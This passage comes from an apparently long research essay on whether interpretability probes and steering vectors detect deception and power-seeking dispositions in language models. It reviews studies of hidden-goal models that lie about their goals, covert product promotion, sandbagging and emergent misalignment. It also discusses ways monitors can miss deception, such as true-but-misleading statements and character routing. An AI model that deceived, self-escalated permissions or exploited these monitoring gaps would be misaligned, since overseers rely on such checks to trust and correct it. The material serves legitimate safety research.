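A power-seeking direction could have the same weakness. If a researcher gets accepting answers by asking the model for them, those answers are also obedient, so the direction may partly measure whether the model is following instructions.

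### Whether a requested lie is a lie

All these tests assume that researchers know which responses are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that they often don't. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause false beliefs to achieve a goal. Chat models rarely do this as the Assistant, so researchers write fictional scenarios that encourage it. The model may treat such a scenario as a request to play a role, in which case its false statements are not attempts to deceive.

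One example comes from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. The prompt makes the model a secret service agent who guards classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but it is hard to say whom Gemini was trying to deceive, since the user had supplied the whole story. The insider-trading scenario has a similar problem, because it casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha.

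Smith and colleagues checked how plausible models find such prompts by asking several Google models whether they would be likely to encounter each MASK prompt in deployment. They asked the same about prompts from real applications. Every model except Gemma 3 27B found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones. Because the question might itself arouse suspicion, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's likely sender. It very often guessed an AI researcher or engineer for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones. As they acknowledge, this doesn't show that a model doubts a prompt's plausibility while it is playing the role.

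A prompt can also change what a model believes, so that it says something false sincerely. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, it was very hard to persuade it otherwise, whereas "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always ended a MASK role. Smith and colleagues think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief, in which case "I am Qwen" would be false but not a lie.

Uncertain labels make a probe's test scores hard to interpret. If the model is only playing a character in its MASK replies, a perfect detector of the model's intent to deceive would not flag them and would score lower as a result, while a detector of lying characters would score perfectly.

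The sleeper agents may insert security holes as a reflex when they see the year, without trying to make anyone believe anything. A bluffing poker player, by contrast, would stop if the opponent could see the cards. To tell a reflex from a strategy, researchers need to vary what the other party knows or believes and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. A probe that detects reflexes may not detect strategies, and Smith and colleagues think the field lacks the clear examples needed to find out.

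### Lies that the transcript does not reveal

Smith and colleagues also consider a simpler target than intent, namely statements the model itself believes are false. They find this promising but expect similar trouble with role-play and changing beliefs. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) adopts this target and provides the best evidence that probes can detect more than a subject.

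The 163,016 training transcripts contain falsehoods that a careful reader could spot, usually because something earlier in the transcript contradicts them. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes-or-no answer. If the assistant has lied and then answers "No", that answer is true, and the transcript counts as honest. The training data therefore include honest confessions, the kind of text that triggered the earlier Llama probe.

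To score a new transcript $T$, the researchers often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in each answer in turn. If $s$ is the probe's score for a falsehood in the last answer, then

$$\text{contrast}(T) = s(T, \text{Yes}) - s(T, \text{No})$$

The contrast should be high after a lie, because "Yes" is then the false answer, and low after an honest reply. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as a long discussion of fraud, cancels out.

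Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probes on falsehoods that the transcript alone doesn't reveal. In one test, they treated a model's answers in a neutral setting as its beliefs. They kept only multiple-choice questions that the model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pressured it to switch. They removed its reasoning, used only replies that didn't mention the hint, and asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the answer key. Their most flexible probe was a small transformer that read six layers and every token of the last exchange. It separated switched answers from unswitched ones almost perfectly in every Qwen3.5 model with at least 9 billion parameters.

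A model that follows a hint may have come to trust it, in which case its new answer is not a lie. The added question partly avoids this problem, because a model that represents the hint as the reason for its answer should also represent "Yes, I would have given the same answer" as false.

Another test used false statements that no prompt had requested. Models from Chinese developers sometimes repeat official positions on sensitive political questions. The researchers had a Claude model judge these models' answers and kept only the clearest cases. On all but the smallest model, every probe design separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUC of at least 0.98. Role-play is unlikely to explain this result, but the false and truthful answers differ in wording, which may have helped the probes.

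The hardest test for a subject detector used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The UK AI Security Institute had made seven of them, including one that silently assumes the user is a woman and one that invents citations. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each version about its own goal and the others' goals, and again removed the reasoning. The same denial is a lie only from a version that has the goal, so a reader who doesn't know how that version was trained can't tell whether it is lying.

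The table gives results for five of the eight. The last column replaces the probe with how strongly the model leans toward "No" over "Yes" when asked whether it responded truthfully.

| Hidden goal | Probe's AUC | Lies caught at 2% false alarms | AUC of the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote a fictional company, Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 0.99 |
| Steer users toward animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% | 0.92 |
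| Invent citations | 0.91 | 37% | 0.86 |
| Assume the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 0.97 |
| Do badly at math in English | 0.63 | 5% | 0.72 |
| Median of all eight | 0.91 | 40% | 0.91 |

A probe that detected only the subject of hidden goals would score matching denials the same, whichever model made them. In one comparison, two versions of a model denied the same goal, one falsely and one truthfully, and the probe separated their denials with an AUC of 0.995. No prompt called for a lie, so the probe can't have relied on an instruction to deceive or a fictional scenario.

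A model might represent its own goal differently just because its training covered that topic heavily. The contrast between "Yes" and "No" makes this explanation less likely, since familiarity with a topic should affect both about equally.

The weak result for math may be due to the model rather than the probe. Training can teach a model to deny something without teaching it that the denial is false. When the researchers put an example of the model's hidden behavior earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They suggest that without the example, the model may not have believed it had the goal.

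The model's own answer did as well as the probe at the median, so these results don't show that a probe is better than asking. Most of these models therefore do not hide their lies very thoroughly from a direct question. The probe seems to read a conflict between what the model has just said and what it represents as true in that context. The results don't show that it reads an intent to mislead, which Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately left out of their definition.

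### Where deceit and disposition come apart

One line of the Bird Labs model's system prompt says whether the user is an enterprise or a free customer. The model recommended Bird Labs to enterprise users in 158 of 159 answers about graphics processors, and never to free users. When asked whether it had a goal of promoting Bird Labs, it said no to both groups, which was a lie only to enterprise users. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise users and 2% of the denials to free users.

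Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character free users talk to might be said to believe that it has no hidden goal. Yet the same network will promote Bird Labs when an enterprise customer asks about processors. An auditor who questioned it as a free user would get a low deception score and would not discover that tendency.

The researchers also used their probes to monitor agents that had a secret side task. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answers. The probes' best AUC on one set of tasks was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that used only the agent's actions. The role-play problem also applies here, because the system prompt assigned the side task and described the agent as a penetration tester helping test safety systems.

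The same question could help with the earlier backup script example, in which a model quietly gives itself permanent administrator rights. If the model represents those rights as something nobody asked for, it knows that "No" is false, and the probe should flag the answer. If it treats the rights as part of doing the job well, "No" is sincere and the score should stay low, even though the model's action is the same.

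The model's closing message, "updated permissions", would be harder to catch because it is true. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) objects to Smith and colleagues' suggestion that a detector of knowing falsehoods could catch all strategic deception, because people often deceive with true statements. He tested truth probes on misleading answers, such as "Most African predators hunt medium-sized prey" in reply to a question about what hippos eat. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on single statements flagged 84% of lies and 54% of misleading truths. Training it on short dialogues raised the share of misleading truths it flagged to 74% and reduced false alarms on honest answers from 23% to 7%. The probe may have been partly detecting irrelevance, since many of the misleading answers don't address the question.

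*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) found that deception probes can miss a harmful model that treats its behavior as acceptable. A power-seeking model might not need to lie. For example, a model that openly asked for permanent administrator rights on every job would have a strong tendency to gather control, but a perfect deception probe would not flag any of its requests. The same probe would flag a harmless model that lied once about a missed deadline.

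## Do steering and fine-tuning show that a direction is a disposition?

Steering can show what a model's activations cause because it changes them, whereas a probe only reads them. Panickssery and colleagues made Llama 2 13B Chat give more self-preserving answers by adding their survival vector, so that vector can cause such answers. This doesn't show that the model uses the same direction when nobody is steering it, or that it has any tendency to preserve itself, since adding the vector could produce these answers even in a model without that tendency.

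Three claims are easy to confuse here, and each needs its own experiment.

| Claim about a power-seeking direction | Experiment that tests it |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency: adding it makes the model seek power | Add the vector to a model that normally defers, and compare with other vectors of the same length |
| Necessity: the model doesn't seek power without it | Remove the direction from a model that does seek power, and compare with removing random directions |
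| Ordinary use: the model's own power-seeking runs through it | Change the activation only as much as it varies without steering, and check that the behavior changes to match |

A direction can pass one test and fail another. Steering with the preference direction almost completely controlled Gemma's choices, but deleting it changed hardly any of them. Removing the pain direction also left nearly all replies unchanged. Even a direction that passed all three tests might not reflect a disposition, because the model might use it only when a user asks for a villain.

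### How steering compares with the model's own activations

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested directly for ordinary use in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, starting with a case where they knew what a model should do with an edited activation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a puzzle in which each move in a list changes a position, and trained it to write the new position each time. One part of the position is a bit that depends on the order of the moves.

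The researchers changed the activation at the written bit to represent the opposite value, without changing the visible text. If the model computes from this activation, it should apply the next move to the altered position. It did so on 80% of test items in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after similar edits in random directions. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the model's answer changed accordingly. So the edit gave the model a position to work from, rather than just pushing it toward a particular answer.

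They then tested ordinary steering vectors on two language tasks, putting verbs into the past tense with a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish with a Llama model. Each prompt contained examples of the task with the answers shuffled, so the model could not tell what to do, but adding the vector made it do the task. They compared the vector with the change that correct examples produce. In the table, an effect of 1 is the gain from copying in the activations from the prompt with correct examples at that layer and every later one.

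| | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector, relative to the natural change | 77 times | 26 times |
| Effect of the full vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Effect of the vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Effect of copying in the natural activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |

The vectors worked only when they were far larger than the natural change. Inserting the model's own activation from the correct prompt at the same layer did almost nothing, so the vectors can't have worked by recreating that activation. The natural state may be spread over several layers or tokens, which this experiment would miss. The experiment also covered only one task per model, chosen because steering worked well on it, and didn't test character traits.

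Comparing the intended vector only with random vectors would have been too lenient a test. In Qwen, a random vector of the same length had an effect of 0.175, well below that of the intended vector. But three other vectors, including one made for a different task, had larger effects than the intended vector, from 0.61 to 0.67. In Llama, only the intended vector worked. Researchers who steer with a power-seeking vector should therefore also try vectors for other traits, such as rudeness or a readiness to say yes.

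Researchers could also adapt the puzzle test by changing which choice gives the model control. In one scenario, a model gains control of a server by accepting administrator rights. In another, accepting them triggers an audit that cancels all its access, while declining lets it keep the access it has. If a steering vector gives the model something like a goal of having control, the model should accept in the first scenario and decline in the second. If it accepts in both, the vector probably promotes accepting offers.

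### Steering a chat model with a description of Alex

Steering can also work with vectors extracted before the model had an Assistant persona. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints from OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. They gave each checkpoint a description of a character, Alex, who either intends harm or is harmless, followed by a situation such as Alex finding a neighbor's wallet. They computed the vector as a difference in means from the continuations in which Alex behaved as described. They made vectors for sycophancy, impoliteness and humor in the same way.

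Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints could steer the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Later vectors generally worked better. The approach also worked on a second model, Apertus-8B, except that most of its "evil" vectors had almost no effect on the chat version.

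Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training draws on traits the network learned in pretraining and changes how strongly it expresses them. That may be right, but their result also shows that successful steering is weak evidence about the Assistant's own dispositions. The vector from third-person text about Alex, a different character, made the chat model's answers more evil. The vectors' strength also didn't depend on how readily a checkpoint could write a character with the trait, since some vectors from checkpoints that rarely succeeded steered as strongly as those from later checkpoints.

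### Persona vectors before and after training

Anthropic's work on persona vectors is the best case for reading directions as dispositions, because it uses these directions to predict how training changes a model. The researchers made vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B by comparing responses that show a trait with responses that don't. They then fine-tuned the models on various datasets, some of which had unexpected effects. For example, a model trained on math problems with wrong answers gave evil, sycophantic or made-up answers, even on other subjects.

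If $\bar a_{\text{before}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{after}}$ are a model's average activations on the same questions before and after fine-tuning, its shift along a persona vector $\hat v$ is

$$\text{shift} = \hat v \cdot (\bar a_{\text{after}} - \bar a_{\text{before}})$$

These shifts correlated strongly with the changes in behavior, whether or not the researchers had intended the change.

Comparing accepting and declining answers cancels the model's stable level $\tau$. Comparing checkpoints avoids part of that problem, because the text $X$ stays the same and the weights change:

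$$\left(\tau' + s'(X)\right) - \left(\tau + s(X)\right) = (\tau' - \tau) + \left(s'(X) - s(X)\right)$$

The primes mark the fine-tuned model. A difference in subject matter can't explain the shift if both checkpoints have processed exactly the same words, as they have when the researcher measures before the reply begins.

The second term remains, however. A model may have changed only in how it responds to those particular questions, so the questions should include many that have nothing to do with the trait. The shift may also reflect the reply the model is about to write. Anthropic found that the "evil" vector becomes active just before an evil response, so a model that has learned to give more evil responses should score higher at that point even if the vector represents only the kind of text about to come. In that case, the correlation is evidence that the model's behavior has changed,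 which is already clear from its responses, but not that a separate trait lies behind the change.

Some datasets raised all three traits together, so part of each correlation may come from a general decline in behavior rather than the specific trait. Fine-tuning can also change how a model represents a trait, as seems to have happened when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist and the old preference probe stopped working. A vector from the old checkpoint would then underestimate how much the trait changed, so the result may not generalize to such cases.

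### Adding the vector during training

The researchers also subtracted the vector from a fine-tuned model. This reduced the unwanted trait, but it could also lower the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Adding the "evil" vector while the model trained on the harmful data, and removing it afterwards, worked better. The finished model was much less evil than one trained without the vector, and its MMLU score barely fell.

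Anthropic compares adding the vector during training to a vaccine. Training changes the weights in whatever way makes the example answers more likely. If the added vector already makes those answers likely, the weights have less to learn, and the tendency to give them mostly disappears when the researchers stop adding the vector. This links the vector to how the model acquires a trait, which steering a finished model can't do. But the method requires only that the vector can produce the behavior, so a vector for the concept of an evil character might protect the model just as well.

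Another experiment predicted the effects of training data in advance. The researchers measured how far the responses in a dataset scored above the model's own responses to the same prompts:

$$\text{projection difference} = \hat v \cdot \left(\bar a_{\text{dataset responses}} - \bar a_{\text{own responses}}\right)$$

They applied this to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Training on the conversations with the highest differences made models show more of the trait than training on a random selection did, and training on those with the lowest differences typically made them show less. This remained true after a language model removed every conversation that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining examples looked innocent, such as requests for romantic role-play, which scored high on sycophancy, and answers to vague questions, which promoted hallucination.

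When the model reads other people's text, the direction reflects something about that text, much as a concept would. After the model is trained on that text, the same direction helps measure what the model has become more inclined to do. These results don't require a separate direction for the disposition.

### A model trained on workplace power-seeking

One experiment applied much of this to power-seeking. An independent researcher wrote 6,000 exchanges in which a Machiavellian character handles situations at work, and used a language model to filter out the openly malicious ones. The researcher then fine-tuned two layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the rest. The tests covered five areas, including shutdown and oversight, resource allocation, and running a group of online gamers. Another language model gave each answer two scores from 1 to 100, one for covert power-seeking and one for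 open malice or advice to break the law.

The original model scored low on both power-seeking and open misalignment. The fine-tuned model averaged 54.4 for power-seeking and 46.4 for open misalignment, so power-seeking spread well beyond the office. Misalignment also rose a good deal, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn one without the other. The researcher emphasizes that misalignment stayed relatively low, and it did score below power-seeking in four of the five areas. But the two scores measure different things on scales that the judge applied separately, so the eight-point gap is hard to interpret.

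To make a vector, the researcher had each model reread its own answers to the questions about organizations, averaged the activations, and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. This differs from comparing two checkpoints on one text. If $T_F$ and $T_B$ are the answers written by the fine-tuned and original models, and $\bar a_F$ and $\bar a_B$ are the averages in each network, then

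$$\bar a_F(T_F) - \bar a_B(T_B) = \left[\bar a_F(T_F) - \bar a_B(T_F)\right] + \left[\bar a_B(T_F) - \bar a_B(T_B)\right]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the new weights with the answers held fixed. The second is the difference between the two sets of answers when both are run through the original network, which would include the effect of any extra talk of influence and rivals. Running the fine-tuned model's answers through the original network would separate the two.

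Adding the vector at its natural size to the original model changed almost nothing. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model still proposed better schools and health care. So the fine-tuning must have done something that a constant shift at two layers doesn't reproduce, such as changing the activations differently for different prompts.

At three and five times the vector's natural size, power-seeking scores rose sharply. At five times, many answers switched between a public-spirited voice and a manipulative one. The researcher suggests that two learned patterns were competing, but allows that the software's token sampling might also explain the switching. The answer about ruling the world, for example, first described a just leader who listens to the people, then a puppet master who controls what they hear. It called the ruler "you" throughout, as if the question had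 been about the user. It described power-seeking at length but stated no plan of the model's own, as one would expect if the vector partly represents the topic of power-seeking.

Adding the vector therefore transferred power-seeking text from one model to the other, but only at exaggerated strength, and the experiment never gave either model a chance to take any actual power. A stronger experiment would let both models work as agents with real permissions and compare the vector with others of the same length.

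### Traits that a model expresses, suppresses or resists

Zeng and colleagues found that a model's most typical traits responded least to steering, which suggests that steerability does not measure dispositions. They made vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and a judge scored how strongly the models' answers expressed each trait, from 0 to 100, with and without steering. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained at most 10 points from it, and steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. They called a trait intractable if it started low and barely moved, or if the model would not write the examples needed to make a vector.

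| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B: natural, steerable, intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural, steerable, intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to patients (17) | 6, 10, 1 | 6, 10, 1 |
| General style and personality (19) | 3, 16, 0 | 7, 7, 5 |
| Teaching young children (8) | 6, 2, 0 | 7, 1, 0 |
| Working as an agent (9) | 9, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0 |

Empathy and trustworthiness were natural in both models, while exaggeration, sycophancy and hallucination were among the traits that steering increased most. This pattern partly reflects the scale, because a trait that already scores 70 can gain at most 30 points. Researchers would have to subtract the vector for a natural trait and see whether the trait fades to find out whether a model depends on that direction, but the audit did not do this systematically. It also did not compare the trait vectors with random ones, so some of the gains may not be specific to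 the trait.

Natural traits did prove robust in one respect. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with every pair of the 19 general traits. In 40 of the 171 pairs, both traits became much weaker than when steered alone. All 40 pairs consisted of two steerable traits, so none included a natural trait.

The clearest case of a vector without a matching disposition is "evil" in gpt-oss-20b. The model refused to write evil examples, so the researchers made the vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to prioritize finishing the task over honesty and consent. Adding this vector to the original model raised its average evil score to 61.6 at the best layer. Some answers still ended in refusal, after the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading toward harmful content. A successful vector is therefore weak evidence that the model it steers has the trait. The label "intractable"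 doesn't guarantee safety either, since it can mean only that one method of making a vector failed.

The audit did not include power-seeking. The nearest traits were probably "autonomous" and "opportunistic", which both models expressed by default. But the scores reflect what the model says it would do, because the questions about agents are hypothetical, such as how it would proceed when a teammate has stopped work.

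### Whether self-description and conduct share a direction

A model's description of itself can differ greatly from its behavior. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six narrow sets of bad examples, all of which produced emergent misalignment. They then showed each fine-tuned model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. The middle column below gives the share of questions for which at least one of ten answers was harmful.

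| Training examples | Questions with a harmful answer | Said it resembled the misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Risky finance, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The researchers also showed each version one of its harmful answers beside a harmless alternative. The finance version picked the harmful answer as more typical of itself 99% of the time, and the insecure-code version did so 14% of the time. A similar split appeared in Llama 3.1 70B.

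To look for an explanation in the activations, the researchers computed two difference-in-means directions for each version. One separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the other separated answers in which the model rated itself misaligned from those in which it rated itself aligned. The cosine similarity between the two directions was close to zero in all six versions, and a probe trained on one kind of answer did not reliably work on the other.

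Weckauff and colleagues suggest that the model encodes its conduct and its self-assessment independently, which would allow the two to diverge. But separate directions can't explain which versions diverged, because the finance, sports and medical versions had them too. The two directions also came from very different text, since the conduct questions called for full answers while many self-assessment questions called for a rating or a choice between labels. Probes for self-assessment already had AUCs above 0.9 at layer 8, which would be expected if they partly detected the wording of the answers. The researchers call this analysis preliminary and did not steer with either direction.

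The directions for harmful conduct were more alike across versions. Their cosine similarities were 0.65 to 0.81 among the finance, sports and medical versions and 0.81 between the legal and security versions. A probe for harmful answers trained on any one version worked better than chance on all the others. Such a probe might therefore catch harmful answers from a version that describes itself as aligned, though it could be detecting harmful content in the text.

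### Risk-taking on questionnaires and in games

Steering allows a stricter test, because a researcher can add the same vector while a model describes itself and while it acts. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did this for risk-taking in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, using four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo-3 and Ministral-3. They measured self-description with a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take risks, and behavior with a card game and a balloon game. In both games, going further brings more reward but raises the chance of losing it.

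They made vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups. The first group came from instructions for a game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible". The second came from the model's own play, by comparing situations in which it was inclined to turn over many cards with those in which it was inclined to turn over few. The third came from descriptions of a person who likes risks, and the fourth came from broad personality profiles that don't mention risk.

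The table shows each group's median effect divided by the spread of the effects of random vectors. The researchers counted an effect only if this ratio exceeded 3.5.

| Source of the vector | Effect on behavior in the games | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 and 33.4 on the two questionnaires |
| The model's own play | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
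| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions and profiles made the models describe themselves as bolder, but had no reliable effect on how they played. Across five such methods, four models and two games, the effect on play never passed the threshold in the intended direction. One of the five methods closely followed Anthropic's recipe for persona vectors. Stronger steering did little to change this. Prompting the models with the same descriptions also changed their answers about themselves far more than their play.

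The instructions seemed to affect both. But an instruction to turn over as many cards as possible calls for a large number as well as a risk. Kocielnik and colleagues also made vectors from contrasts that don't mention risk, such as "Always turn over many cards" versus "Always turn over few cards". This card vector changed play in the card game more than the vector from the explicit command to take risks. After they removed twelve directions for superficial features like these, the instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behavior, while the vectors from the model's own play kept 74%.

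Those vectors come closest to a disposition, because the model's own decisions determined which situations went into each average. But a vector from one game had only 7% of its usual effect in the other, so it did not represent a general tendency to take risks. Similarly, a vector made from a model's decisions to keep server permissions might have no effect on whether the model hoards money or copies itself.

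Directions that changed behavior were nearly perpendicular to directions that changed self-description. The absolute cosine similarity between two directions was on average 0.41 higher when they affected the same thing than when they affected different things. A vector also kept 92% to 102% of its effect after the researchers removed the other group's directions from it. They could therefore combine one vector of each kind. When both vectors pointed toward risk or both toward caution, self-description and behavior moved together in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-description vector, the two moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, so a model could report more caution while taking more risks.

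A further experiment shows how a necessity test can mislead. When the researchers removed the twelve superficial directions from the vectors that changed self-description, the vectors kept about 65% of their effect. When they removed the same directions from the model's activations throughout the network, the effect disappeared, whereas removing twelve random directions left it intact. The model apparently needs some of the superficial directions to turn any influence into a questionnaire rating. Similarly, if deleting a power-seeking direction stopped a model from accepting more control, the model might need that direction to answer questions of that kind on any topic.

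The researchers measured single decisions in two games, using the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. In the balloon game, the valid answers received only about 4% of the total probability, so those results are less natural than the ones for cards. The study also covers only risk-taking in fairly small models. Still, it raises a doubt about power-seeking vectors made from questions such as "Would you accept more control over the company's servers?" The answers describe what the model would do, so adding the vector may change how the model describes itself without changing what it does with the servers. To check, a researcher could add the vector while the model repairs a backup script and count how often the model keeps permissions that the job doesn't require.

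## If the Assistant is itself a learned character, does the distinction survive?

The tests so far contrast the character a model is playing with what the model itself tends to do. But if the Assistant is also a character, a chat model is in character nearly all the time, so it is unclear what "the model itself" could mean.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this idea in full in *The Persona Selection Model*, crediting earlier writers. They argue that a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, because predicting a speech or a story requires a model of what the speaker believes and wants. Post-training then selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. On this view, to predict what a chat model will do, we should ask what the Assistant would do, according to the network's model of the Assistant.

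A simple version treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If the developer trains the network to give reply $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability of each possible character $k$ changes according to

$$P_{\text{new}}(k) \propto P_{\text{old}}(k)\,P(y \mid k, x)$$

Suppose the network starts 98% confident that the Assistant is an honest programmer and 2% confident that it is a malicious one. The honest programmer would put a security hole in one program out of 1,000, and the malicious one would do so in half of them. A single example of insecure code then raises the probability of the malicious programmer to about 91%. This would explain emergent misalignment, since someone who sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways too. It would also explain why the broad misbehavior doesn't appear when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. An honest programmer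 would write it on request, so the example is no longer evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues think the strict form of this account, in which post-training only changes the probabilities of existing characters, is too strong.

If the Assistant is, roughly, a learned character, then the model's concept of the Assistant partly coincides with the model's own disposition. That concept would include how much the Assistant wants power, and would help determine what the model does. A direction that tracks the current speaker's desire for power would then nearly measure the model's disposition when the Assistant is the one speaking. A direction that tracks power-seeking as a topic would still measure something different, because a network can represent power-seeking in a news story without attributing it to the Assistant.

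### Evidence for a selected character

Some of the evidence comes from models that act on descriptions. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no examples of German responses.

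Other evidence comes from behavior that is hard to explain except as imitation. When explaining why humans crave sugar, Claude has referred to "our ancestors". While running a vending machine business, a Claude model told a customer that it would deliver products in person and that it was wearing a blazer and a red tie. In a test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal. But the test is weak evidence of a disposition to scheme, because the researchers supplied the idea of a secret goal and the model only had to say what it was.

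Evidence from activations also suggests that post-training reuses much of what the network already had. The Assistant Axis exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters. In GPT-4o, a feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Marks and colleagues warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would overcount them. Some features appear only after post-training, though one study put them at under 1% of the total. Many of these concern refusals or questions about the model's emotions.

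Some chat model behavior doesn't look like a character's behavior. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning, answered that this was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Nearly nonsensical strings found by computer search can make models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Marks and colleagues interpret such cases as failures of execution, as when an author lacks the skill to write a character well.

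That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because humanlike behavior supports it and inhuman behavior can count as poor simulation. However, Marks and colleagues say that text with some purpose other than portraying the character would count against it. Their example is a novelist who hides coded messages in the digits in a character's dialogue.

### What else might have goals

A model could play the Assistant most of the time and still have goals that aren't the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues describe several ways this might work, and one picture in which it doesn't happen. What a low score on a power-seeking direction means when the Assistant is speaking depends on which picture is right.

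| Picture | What has goals | What the low score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth, an alien creature wearing a mask | The network, which plays the Assistant for its own reasons | Very little, because the mask could be meek when the network is not |
| Actor | A humanlike character who is playing the Assistant | The actor may still want power, and could let this distort the performance |
| Narrative | Nobody in particular, but the story has a direction | The Assistant is harmless so far, though the plot may corrupt it |
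| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which character to run | The Assistant is harmless, but the choice of characters may not be |
| Operating system | Only the characters, which a neutral network simulates | The model is unlikely to seek power while it is the Assistant |

The router is the least familiar of these. Suppose a developer trains a model to keep users engaged, and the model learns a router that switches characters until one holds the user's attention. The system would pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

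Marks and colleagues describe a similar route to deception. In their example, a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. The developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob for questions about the Olympics. Bob doesn't know what happened, so no character is lying, and a probe for conflicts between what the speaker says and believes might find nothing. A router could also send every question about server permissions to a character who sincerely thinks it should have those permissions.

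The evidence doesn't settle which picture is right. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it continued the text as though it were part of a programming file, much as a base model might. This counts against a strong shoggoth view, because the network showed no sign of pursuing a goal without the Assistant. Gilg and colleagues also found no particular bias toward the Assistant's preferences when Gemma played other characters.

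A coin-flip test like Nguyen's points the other way. In one example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with the result of the flip, it wrote the outcome that led to its preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The pretrained network behind it typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. A strictly neutral simulator would not let the Assistant's preferences influence the user's coin. But the operating system picture can allow some of the Assistant's traits to leak into other characters, and a shoggoth or a narrative that favors the Assistant would also explain the result.

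Marks and colleagues expect that much larger-scale post-training could produce goals outside any character. Networks trained from scratch by trial and error have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, so goal-directed behavior doesn't require characters. In its summary of the post, *The persona selection model*, Anthropic says it is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that the account is complete or will remain accurate.

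### What "the model's own" can refer to

In *Where is the Mind?*, the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin ask which entity a language model's beliefs and desires would belong to, if it has any. The network and the computer running it both seem poor candidates. The network behaves very differently across conversations, and a data center can spread one conversation over several machines and run many conversations on each. Beckmann and Butlin favor three other candidates, and the same power-seeking score would lead to a different conclusion for each.

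Suppose a model spends an hour doing a company's accounts as the Assistant, then drifts into a grandiose character who argues that it should run the company, and the power-seeking score rises sharply.

On the virtual instance view, the subject is the network as it runs in one conversation, so the bookkeeper and the would-be ruler are the same subject with a changed character. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod passed through his brain. People still regard him as one person. On this view, the high score would show that the subject who did the accounts has come to want power.

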